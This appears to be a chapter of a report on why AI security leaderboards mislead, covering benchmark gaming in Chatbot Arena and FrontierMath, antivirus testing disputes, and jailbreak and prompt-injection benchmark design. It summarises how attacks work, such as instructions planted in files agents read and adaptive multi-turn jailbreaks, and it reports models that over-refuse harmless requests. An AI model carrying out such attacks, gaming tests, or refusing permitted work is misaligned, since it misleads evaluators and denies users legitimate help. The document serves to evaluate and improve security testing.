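The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error on the two copies, around 20 points each way, overlap, so the gap between them is noise. That is true, but a developer that picks its best score benefits from that noise. If these are the usual 95% margins, a developer that entered ten identical copies and kept the best would expect a rating about 15 points too high.

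LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new users vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues estimate a larger gain from a simulation, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Their result also depends on how much the simulated versions differ from each other, which they had to assume. LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck alone looks closer to the truth.

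LMArena sees nothing wrong with the gain from choosing among versions that really differ, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version Arena users like best may not be the best for anyone else. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard results are weak evidence about a live site with human voters, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge.

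This is a reasonable defence of Chatbot Arena. It is less reassuring for security benchmarks, because most of them use a fixed set of prompts and a program as judge. A developer that has seen the attacks can train its model to refuse those particular attacks, and the model's score will then improve more than its security.

The critics also have a stake, since most of the lead researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They declare this in the paper. LMArena says that Cohere tested nine unreleased models there in 2025, two or three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had already explained that Cohere's private entries were part of their experiment and that it had never made any before. But LMArena doesn't deny the most important point here, that developers tested many versions in private and chose which one to release.

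The site, now called Arena, still allows this. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets any developer test several unreleased versions anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. But if a model was tested this way, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. This removes most of the luck from the final rating. Outsiders don't learn how many versions the developer tried, though Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish that number.

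### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A funder can also influence a benchmark before anyone runs it. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models such as GPT-4 scored below 2% at the time, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then announced its o3 model with a score of just over 25%, and the public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

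Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, owns them, and has access to most of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before the o3 launch. However, the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. Many didn't know, and Epoch accepts that it should have told them.

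None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that made the matter public, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. OpenAI also has its own reason to avoid doing so, since its engineers can't measure a model's ability with problems whose answers it has memorised. But a verbal agreement is hard for outsiders to check, and in those first weeks readers did not know of any arrangement to check.

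The better safeguard was a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions the funder can't see. Epoch AI first described this as a set that OpenAI had not seen, but later clarified that it was still finalising the 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the answers. The set would still be useful, because a large gap between a model's scores on these problems and on the rest would suggest that it had learned the answers to the rest.

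### Security benchmarks

No study appears to have measured how sponsorship or ownership affects AI security benchmarks, and doing so would be hard. *Epistemic Corruption* explains that researchers can study the effect of drug funding because most trial reports list their funders, and because trials in one area are often similar enough to pool. Security leaderboards have perhaps a dozen publishers, who use different attacks, judges and model versions. If Cisco and Stanford disagree about a model, the differences between their tests are enough to explain it, and nobody can tell whether their interests also contributed.

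In *Everyone Wins Their Own Benchmark* (Johnson, 2026), an employee of the software security company Endor Labs writes that vendors who publish a security benchmark almost always win it. She includes her own employer, which had just won its own comparison of tools that look for flaws in code. Her claim is based only on her own reading, and it mostly concerns vendors who rank their own products against competitors'. Among publishers of AI security tables, it applies most directly to AI developers that test their rivals. It applies less directly to Cisco and Lakera, which have no model of their own in the rankings to favour.

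Evidence from drug trials supports moderate suspicion of results that suit their publisher, but the size of this bias in AI security is unknown.

### How a stake acts without fraud

A publisher's interests can shape a table even if every number in it is correct, often without the publisher noticing. The easiest way is probably the choice of rival. GLM-5.2, for example, looks weak next to Claude and strong next to Grok. Alder's developer could also compare its new model with last year's version of Birch, which doesn't help someone choosing between current models. The developer may have an innocent reason for using the older version, such as already having its results.

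The choice of test can work in a similar way. Johnson notes that most vendor benchmarks begin as internal tests for the company's own engineers, who spend months improving the product on what those tests measure. When the company later publishes the same test with competitors included, its product naturally does well against products developed using different tests.

A developer can make its model look more secure by testing it several times and reporting only the best result. Suppose attacks on Alder succeed 45% of the time in the long run, and its developer tests it on five different sets of 20 harmful requests. The results will vary by chance, and the lowest of the five success rates will be about 32% on average. Reporting only that set improves the published result by about 13 points with no change to the model. The developer may believe it has a good reason to leave out the other four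 sets, such as badly worded requests. But people tend to look for faults in a test when they dislike the result, and a publisher who checks only the disappointing runs will find faults mainly in those.

Unpublished runs have a similar effect. Alder's developer could leave Alder's poor multi-turn results unpublished, and a security company could test ten attacks and report only the two that broke every model. Readers who don't know about the other eight will think the models are weaker than they are.

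A developer can also submit a version built to do well in the test, which ordinary customers never get. The antivirus industry calls this a "golden sample". Singh and colleagues complained that nothing guaranteed that the model on Chatbot Arena was the one customers could use. Arena now requires a developer that wants an early place on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the two are identical, and removes the model if they turn out to differ.

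Finally, a publisher can report fair numbers and then overstate them in the summary. This may be why conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored drug studies than in others. A busy buyer is likely to read the summary first and may never reach the numbers.

### The antivirus precedent

Antivirus companies and the firms that test their products have fought over these problems for years, sometimes in court. In 2016 CrowdStrike, a security company, hired the testing firm NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike ended the arrangement because it doubted the quality of the tests, which had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then obtained Falcon through a reseller and included it in a public comparison.

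CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017 to stop it from publishing test results. The court refused to block publication on the 13th, and NSS Labs published on the 14th (SecurityWeek, *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*). CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, did badly in the tests. NSS Labs called itself an independent tester, but it also sold its own threat protection platform (Dark Reading, 2017).

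CrowdStrike had a strong interest in attacking the unfavourable NSS Labs result that it tried to suppress, but its criticism seems to have been right. Two years later, the companies settled, and NSS Labs withdrew the result and apologised. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), NSS Labs admitted that the test was incomplete and that it had not configured Falcon properly with its prevention features on. The settlement is confidential, and NSS Labs may have apologised just to end an expensive lawsuit, but its admission is quite specific, which makes that less likely.

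The industry had meanwhile produced a standard meant to prevent such disputes. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is a non-profit whose members are mostly vendors, with some testers. Under AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a tester writes a plan and notifies every vendor whose product it may include, between two months and five business days before the test starts. Vendors can comment on the plan. After the test they can comment on the results, and AMTSO publishes the comments of vendors that formally took part. The tester must disclose any material conflict of interest it knows of. AMTSO then confirms whether the test followed the procedure, but doesn't vouch for the accuracy of the results.

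Vendors can't stop publication under this system, and AMTSO doesn't let them change their comments after submitting them.

NSS Labs thought the standard made things worse. In September 2018 it sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under antitrust law. According to the order in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* (2019), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, NSS Labs argued that advance notice lets vendors tailor their products to the test, and alleged that the three vendors had agreed to boycott any tester that wouldn't give it.

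The judge dismissed the claims in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to try again. She noted that the standard was voluntary and that NSS Labs had gone on testing without following it. NSS Labs also hadn't shown how much of the market the vendors controlled, or that ESET, which had voted against the standard, was part of any conspiracy. The company dropped the suit instead of amending it, so no court decided whether advance notice helps vendors cheat.

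The worry is reasonable and would apply to AI as well. A developer that learns which attacks a leaderboard will use can perhaps block several of them within days. But a tester can announce its method and settings without revealing the attacks. Advance notice of the settings might well have prevented the mistake with Falcon, and it would have given CrowdStrike little help in beating the test.

AMTSO's own make-up is a harder problem. Of the 15 people it lists in the working group behind the 2019 version of its testing rules, only two worked for test labs, so vendors had much more say than testers. AMTSO replies that its board includes both testers and vendors so that nobody can abuse their power. That may protect vendors from one another, but it protects testers less well against interests that the vendors share.

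NSS Labs also removed low-scoring vendors' names from its 2019 comparison, according to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*. Its chief executive called this a "promote, not demote" approach. He didn't say the lawsuits were the reason, but a small testing firm that has just been through several has an obvious motive to avoid another. Buyers could no longer use the comparison to identify which products to avoid.

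The standard remained in use after the dispute ended. In January 2026 a Polish foundation published AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology*, a test plan written to follow version 1.3 of the standard. According to AMTSO's *Documents* page, the organisation adopted its first guidelines for testing security products for AI agents in September 2026.

### What the remedies can do

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It lets readers treat a result with more caution, and it would have spared Epoch most of its trouble. But it doesn't change the result. Drug trials usually declare their funding, which lets researchers measure the effect of sponsorship, and they still find one. Disclosure also has to come before readers form an opinion. Someone who read o3's score on launch day and learned a month later who owned the problems had probably already formed one.

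A plan registered in advance deals with repeated tries and unpublished runs. If a publisher commits to four attacks, one set of requests and one rule for the judge, readers can see if it reports only three of the attacks. The publisher can still write a biased plan, for example by leaving out the kind of attack its favourite model handles worst.

The evidence from medicine on whether publishing a protocol limits sponsors' influence is a little discouraging. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials*, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials that made their full protocol available and in 84% of those that didn't. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that publishing a protocol made trials less favourable. This may be because few people compare the protocol with the final report, so publishing it doesn't restrain researchers.

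Singh and colleagues propose stricter rules for leaderboards that let developers test privately. The site would publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and limit each developer to a fixed number of versions at a time, perhaps three. Publishing every score would let readers see how many tries a good result took. It might also lead developers to test less, because a bad score for an unfinished model would be embarrassing, and the public would then learn less about models before release.

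Companies should also be able to correct facts before publication. In the Falcon case, CrowdStrike knew how its product should be set up and the tester evidently didn't. But companies shouldn't be able to veto publication or delay it until the model is out of date. Their corrections will still mostly push scores up, because a developer will complain about an error that lowers its score but is unlikely to mention one that raises it. A publisher can reduce this bias by applying each correction to every model. If Alder's developer shows that the judge misreads replies in French, for instance, the publisher should mark every model's French replies again, including the ones that had counted in Alder's favour.

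Open data allows outsiders to check the scoring and find bad requests. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. But released data shows only the runs a publisher chose to release. Singh and colleagues identified the private versions partly by collecting thousands of contests from the site themselves. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators, such as Scale AI, that hide some or all of their process. A publisher that releases only some of its prompts, as Scale does with *FORTRESS*, could periodically check whether models do much better on the public ones, which would suggest that developers had trained on them.

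Replication by someone with no stake is the strongest check, but what it catches depends on how much the second tester changes. Rerunning the same prompts will expose invented figures and lucky runs, but not a prompt set that favours one model, because it will favour that model again. The second tester has to write new requests that fit the same threat model to detect that bias, which takes nearly as much work as creating the original benchmark. Closed models also change over time, so the two testers may not be testing the same version.

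If a different company paid for each edition of a leaderboard, or several paid into a common fund, the publisher would depend less on pleasing any one of them to get the next contract. Limits on a single client's share of an auditor's fees serve a similar purpose. Rotating or pooling funders would not remove an interest that they all share. If only AI developers paid, they would still have reason to prefer tests that make models look safe, while security companies would have reason to prefer tests that make models look unsafe. Funding from both groups might work better, though they would probably disagree about which attacks to test.

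A publisher of a security leaderboard could do most of this for little money. It could name its funders, post its plan a few weeks ahead, give each developer the same few days to check the settings, print any objections unedited, and say how many runs it made. Replication is the expensive part, and a government or foundation would probably need to pay for it.

### Contracts that limit testing

All these remedies depend on someone being allowed to run the test and publish the result, and contracts can prevent that. NSS Labs alleged that antivirus vendors wrote licences forbidding comparative tests and barring customers from lending their copies for them. The District Court found too little detail in the complaint to support this, and noted that NSS Labs hadn't even alleged that ESET's licence contained such a ban. So the case doesn't establish how common the restrictions were.

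Some vendors evidently thought restrictions on testing were common enough to object to. Sophos, which sells antivirus software, has called on vendors to remove "arbitrary and excessive restrictions" on testing products and publishing factual results. It also wants test reports to list which vendors took part and which declined.

A ban of this kind hurts buyers even if the vendor never enforces it, because a careful tester will leave the product out and the table will cover only companies that allow comparison. A ban only on publication is worse in one respect, because the tester may know that a product is weak and be unable to say so.

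Such terms would be more effective against testers of AI models. NSS Labs could go to a reseller because antivirus software runs on the customer's own machine. A closed AI model runs on the developer's servers or a cloud company's, so a tester needs an account, has to accept its terms, and can lose it. The terms differ between providers and change over time, so anyone planning a comparison has to read the ones in force on the day of the test for each model and service, and should ideally keep a copy. An enterprise contract may add conditions that the public terms don't have.

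Open-weight models mostly avoid the problem of access, since a tester can download one and run it privately, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. This helps scrutiny, but it could also skew the public record. If the makers of closed models restricted testing, most published failures would come from open models, even if closed models were easier to attack.

Contracts with a funder can also restrict publication. OpenAI's agreement with Epoch AI left Epoch free to test any model on FrontierMath and publish the scores, which is the most important freedom for an evaluator. But Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to show the commissioned problems to anyone else, including a rival developer that suspected something was wrong with them.

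## Choosing the models, settings and harmful requests

A publisher with permission to test a model still has to choose a version and settings. A leaderboard may list a product name such as "GPT-5", but the score describes only the configuration tested, which is one version of the product on a particular date with particular settings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a model's reply as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system, P is the prompt and φ stands for all the settings. Changing φ can change the reply even if L and P stay the same.

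### Versions, prompts and limits

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the files and other material that 19 models read while working as command-line agents. The attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against GPT-5 Nano, so a table that says only "GPT-5" may not make clear which model was tested. The date matters too, because companies change closed models and eventually withdraw them. Claude 3 Haiku went out of service before the team could measure how well it worked without attacks, and outsiders can't measure this now.

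The system prompt can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings about planted instructions to the prompts of five models, using the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop and also got better at its normal work, while Gemma 3 12B got worse at its own. So even when every model gets the same prompt, the choice of prompt helps some models more than others.

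AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, includes an optional defence that repeats the user's request to the model. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) used this defence in every AgentDojo run because it improves both security and usefulness. Those scores aren't comparable with AgentDojo scores from runs without the defence.

Temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary, affects results much more when a publisher allows many tries than when it allows one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model, under about 50 settings. A single try worked about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of 49 tries would work rose with temperature.

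Many recent models also let the customer choose how long a model reasons before answering. Extra reasoning could help a model notice a trick, but it could also help it carry out an attacker's instructions properly, so it's hard to predict whether the score will rise or fall. A publisher that runs one model at its highest reasoning level and another at its default is partly comparing settings.

Limits on length or cost can make a model look more secure than it is. In *Heads of Security* (2026), a run that exceeds a set limit ends, and both the user's task and the attacker's task count as failures, so a long-winded agent will look resistant to attack. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, at 3.2%, but a cost cap had cut its runs short, and they warn readers not to take the figure as robustness. A language model produced that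 figure by reading records of the runs. Automatic checks for traces of a successful attack, such as stolen files, gave 11.4%, which puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 seventh. In chat tests, a short length limit may instead make a model look less secure. HarmBench's developers found that success rates fell as models wrote longer replies, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge was at fault.

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that shows the model web pages or files and turns its decisions into clicks and commands. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several models in several web-browsing harnesses and found that the harness, the model and the combination of the two all affected security. Because the combination matters, the most secure model in one harness may not be the most secure in another.

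Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, where only 102 worked again. The drop probably overstates how much protection the tools give. Some attacks would have failed on a second try anyway. Also, just over half of the replays used GPT-4o mini, which could finish only about a fifth of its users' tasks in one tool and a seventh in the other.

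### The model alone and the service customers get

The "base models" in Cisco's tests are finished models without outer filters, although elsewhere in the field a base model is one that has had no training to refuse. Testing a model without these filters shows how much resistance the developer has trained into it, which a company needs to know if it plans to build a product on the model and add its own filters. Testing the service with its filters and monitors on shows what an attacker with an ordinary account would face, which is more useful to a customer who will use the service as provided.

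The two tests can rank models differently. Suppose Alder's developer runs a filter on its own service that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and Birch's developer has no filter. Alder's mean attack success rate falls from 45% to about 23%, well below Birch's 40%. The 23% is the relevant figure for a bank that buys Alder's service, and the 45% for a company that builds on the unfiltered model.

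Sambamoorthy and colleagues can't switch off certain cloud filters. If those filters cover only some of the models, Cisco's ranking depends partly on where it rented each one. However, when Nguyen and colleagues changed only the service that delivered a model, attack success differed by 2.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

### Whether the requests are harmful

A jailbreak comparison should use requests that are harmful in the way its label says. Researchers call this content validity, or how well a test's items represent what the test claims to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues found it lacking in an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues, which used 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use, based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

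Chu and colleagues also sent the prompts without any attack. Between 31% and 52% of them still counted as successes, depending on the model, and the figure reached 80% or more in some categories, such as adult content. Either the models had very weak safeguards or many of the prompts weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and concluded that many were harmless. One of the adult-content prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

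They then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force during the original study. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one prompt. Seven were borderline, and for two, complying clearly would not break it. Several prompts ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, such as write campaign materials, and a model that says yes and asks for details hasn't yet broken the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. Because so few of the prompts ask for clear violations, that figure is weak evidence of how well the ban works.

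All six critics work at Microsoft, which develops models and wrote one of the policies in question, so the company has some interest in showing that models break the rules less often than reported. But the critics print the ten political prompts with their reasons for each verdict, so readers can judge for themselves. A stricter reader might count a few of the borderline prompts as violations, though it would be hard to count the dating-app prompt as one.

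Including harmless requests in a test penalises the models that handle them correctly. If three of the ten requests in the Alder and Birch test were harmless, and Alder answered all three while Birch refused them, Alder's attack success rate would be 30 percentage points higher than if it had also refused. A buyer would mistake Alder's correct answers for a security weakness.

Requests can also be too obviously harmful. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that popular public sets of requests rely on blatant wording that models learn to refuse. They also found that over 45% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, one such set, are nearly identical to others in it.

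Even a good set of questions can become biased when a publisher samples from it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, ranked five language models on five sets of questions. For three of the sets, they used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to remove the easy questions, then drew 100 at random from the rest. If "easy" meant that the Qwen model already answered safely, the remaining questions are mostly ones that Qwen models answer badly. This would put Qwen3-VL at a disadvantage compared with GPT-5.2. Qwen3-VL finished fourth, 1.9 points behind Doubao 1.8, and the filter could have caused a gap that small. But the overall bias could be smaller, or even favor Qwen3-VL, because another Qwen model judged most of the replies.

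### One request under different rules

Developers forbid different things. Suppose two of the ten requests ask for election adverts aimed at particular groups of voters, which Alder's developer forbids and Birch's developer permits. If Birch writes both adverts, it has followed its developer's rules, but a publisher that applies the rules of Alder's developer to every model will count two failures. A developer that tests its rivals is especially likely to apply its own rules to every model, since its staff know those rules best.

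The publisher could instead hold each model to its own developer's policy. But a developer could then improve its score by forbidding less, without making its model more secure. Or the publisher could use only the requests that every developer forbids, such as help with weapons. This comparison is the fairest, but it leaves out contested subjects that a buyer may care about, such as political advertising or medical advice.

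OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu and colleagues first published their study, so the same reply could break the rules in one edition of a leaderboard but not in the next. A publisher that scores models against company policies should say which versions it used.

For agents, the publisher can write the rules into the test. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives each scenario its own policy on who may do what. An assistant might be allowed to summarise a sales report but not to send customer records outside the company, whichever developer made the model. This removes the dispute over developers' policies, but the usefulness of the results to a buyer depends on whether the invented policies resemble those of the buyer's workplace.

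### Public and private test sets

A publisher can release its requests or keep them private. If they are public, developers can block them with a filter or train on them, sometimes unintentionally, because training data includes text from the web. Researchers call such training contamination. It can make a model look more secure than it is in a test of resistance and more capable than it is in a test of skill.

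Old public test cases can also become too easy. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected published prompt injections worked on a recent model, but 17.5% of newly generated ones did. The new ones may have been harder to resist, so this doesn't prove contamination. But the model would have received a perfect score on a leaderboard that used only the published cases.

EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, shows how hard contamination is to rule out. It measures how well AI agents find, fix and exploit bugs in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). It does not test a model's resistance to attack. OpenZeppelin (2026) points out that most of the benchmark's 120 bugs come from public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.6's training data runs to May 2025 and GPT-5.2's to August 2025, so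 the models had probably seen reports that describe many of the bugs. EVMbench turns off web access during the test so that models can't look up those reports, but they may still remember them from training.

OpenZeppelin infers this from the dates and doesn't show that any model recalled an answer. It then examined bugs from audits after August 2025, which the models are least likely to have memorised, and concluded that four of the bugs EVMbench rates as highly severe are impossible to exploit. A model that reported these bugs would therefore gain marks for a wrong answer. In two of them, the supposed theft depends on an arithmetic error that would make the program stop and undo the transaction.

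OpenZeppelin sells security audits, so it could lose business if buyers came to trust AI auditors. It also recommends that experienced human researchers check such benchmarks, and it is working on its own AI security tools. But its four objections are specific, and anyone who can read the code can check them. OpenAI also has a stake, because GPT-5.2 is among the models EVMbench compares.

Keeping the requests private prevents most contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults like these. To test a closed model, a publisher has to send the requests to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep a copy unless the contract forbids it. Replacing the requests regularly reduces this risk, but scores from different editions then come from different tests.

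### Weak models that look secure

In a test of prompt injection, an agent that isn't good enough to do what the attacker wants will look secure. Suppose two agents, Alder and Birch, each face 20 injected tasks and try to follow the planted instructions in half of them. Alder can complete 18 of the 20 tasks, but Birch only four. If an agent's ability to do a task has no bearing on whether it tries, Alder will complete nine tasks for the attacker and Birch two. Their attack success rates will be 45% and 10%, although they are equally easy to divert.

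This may explain some of the results from Nguyen and colleagues. Attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, so the older model looks more secure. But without any attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5% of its users' tasks, while GPT-5 completed 92.5%. Ability is not the whole explanation, since GPT-5.4 was as useful as GPT-5 but attacks on it succeeded about half as often. Llama 3.2 3B was as poor at the tasks as GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet attacks on it succeeded 29.9% of the time.

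One remedy is to record whether the planted instructions diverted the agent, separately from whether it finished the attacker's task. WASP, a test for web agents that *Meta-SecAlign* uses, reports both. Wu and colleagues pair every attack with a harmless task that needs the same steps, and count a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent can do the harmless version. By this method, attacks succeeded on nine of the 18 tasks Alder could do and two of the four Birch could do, which is 50% for each, but Birch's result rests on only four tasks. The uncorrected 10% is a reasonable estimate of the harm Birch would do today, though a buyer shouldn't expect it to stay that low after an upgrade.

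### Models that refuse everything

Refusing too much has a similar effect. Suppose Alder refuses all ten harmful requests and all ten harmless ones, while Birch complies with one of the harmful requests and answers nine of the harmless ones. Alder's attack success rate is 0% and Birch's is 10%, so Alder ranks higher on security even though it answered none of the harmless requests.

Real models are less extreme, but refusing more doesn't reliably make them safer. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. The table below shows results for five of the models on one of the paper's test sets. Lower is better in both columns.

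| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Falcon ranks first on security alone, but it leads Qwen by only 0.16 points and refuses nearly 12 times as many harmless prompts. Most buyers would be better off with Qwen. Airavata, developed for India, does badly on both measures. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what to buy now.

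Asif and colleagues tested 13 models, some of them much newer. In their preliminary results, Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest rate of unsafe actions, at 4%, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 2%. But it wrongly refused 17% of the time and completed only 72% of harmless tasks. Their combined scores match the geometric mean of the harmless completion rate and 100 minus the unsafe rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, that is the square root of 96 × 72, or about 83, which ranks it seventh. Llama 3.3 70B had an unsafe rate of 7% but completed 97% of harmless tasks, so it rises from fourth by unsafe rate to second by combined score. Three of the five authors work at IBM, which also makes models, but the table includes no IBM models.

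The same problem affects comparisons of added defences. In *The Devil is in the Context*, the filters DeBERTa and PromptArmor each let through 7.5% of the new attacks, but the agent stayed useful on 40% of tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. The percentages all fit a set of 40 cases, so the equal security results may reflect three successful attacks against each filter.

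## Choosing the attack families

After choosing the models, settings and harmful requests, a publisher has to choose which attacks to use. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism, and each family represents a different kind of attacker. A model may resist one kind but not another, so the choice of families can determine which model ranks first.

### The main divisions

Attacks differ in at least six ways. The table gives a typical real attacker for each side of each division.

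| Division | The first stands for | The second stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn or multi-turn | Someone who pastes in a jailbreak found on a forum | A patient user who rephrases after each refusal |
| Static or adaptive | A person or script reusing published attacks on many products | Someone determined to break one particular product |
| Direct request or prompt injection | A user who wants forbidden help | An outsider, such as a fraudster who emails the user's assistant |
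| Text or images | A user typing into a chat window | A user who uploads a picture, or an outsider who plants one on a web page |
| One language or many | An attacker who works only in English | An attacker who works in another language, or switches to one hoping the safeguards are weaker there |
| Automated or human | A group that generates thousands of attacks cheaply | A skilled person who spends days on one target |

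Six two-way choices give 64 combinations, and no publisher tests them all. Some of the divisions are also easy to confuse. For example, a multi-turn attack is still static if the attacker wrote every message in advance, and a single-turn attack is adaptive if the attacker rewrites it after each failure and tries again in a new conversation.

Two published figures can be impossible to compare when one comes from static attacks and the other from adaptive ones. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 for prompt injection, while Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attempts on its browser agent succeeded. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI used known attacks on one kind of system, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted in real time across 129 browser environments. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's model is about eight times as secure.

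Prompt injection tends to succeed more often than a direct request. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Direct attempts to make an agent take a prohibited action succeeded 4.2% of the time, and indirect ones, which plant instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded 36.8% of the time. A company that wants a chatbot for its staff may care mostly about the first figure, but one whose agent reads customers' emails should care a lot about the second. Cisco files some attacks typed by the user under "direct prompt injection", so a buyer who sees that phrase shouldn't assume that the publisher tested planted instructions.

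Adding images to the attacks can also change the ranking. When Ma and colleagues attacked five models with text alone, Grok 4.1 Fast came second and Qwen3-VL fourth. The two swapped places when the attacks combined text and images, while GPT-5.2 came first both times. Grok came last on the ordinary safety tests, which had no jailbreaks added. Ma and colleagues summarize it as last or near last on everything, which contradicts its second place against text attacks. GPT-5.2 gave safe replies 78% of the time across 18 languages, compared with 92% on a mostly English set of tests, though the two sets may not have been equally hard.

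Human attackers cost more than automated ones, and their attention is harder to divide equally among models. In *CAISI's Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US institute argues that human attackers are still worth using because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailoring them to the target.

### Cisco's study of 15 proprietary models

The best evidence on single-turn and multi-turn attacks comes from *Proprietary Problems*, which Cisco published in May 2026. Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, all without added guardrails. It sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The second set therefore differs from the first in being both multi-turn and adaptive.

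Single-turn attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The table shows nine of the models, ordered by single-turn rate. The single-turn rates for Nova Lite and Nova Micro are calculated from their multi-turn rates and the changes Cisco reports. Lower rates are better, and the last column is the unweighted average of the two.

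| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 33.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | 21.0% |
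| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 61.2% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | 46.2% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | 47.9% |

The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning both rise by more than 54 points under multi-turn attack, while those for Amazon's three Nova models fall. Gemini 3 Pro drops from fourth to eighth of these nine models. Nova 2 Lite is sixth on single-turn attacks but has the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. A buyer who saw only the single-turn column would choose Gemini 3 Pro over any of the Nova models, but the multi-turn column alone would reverse that choice.

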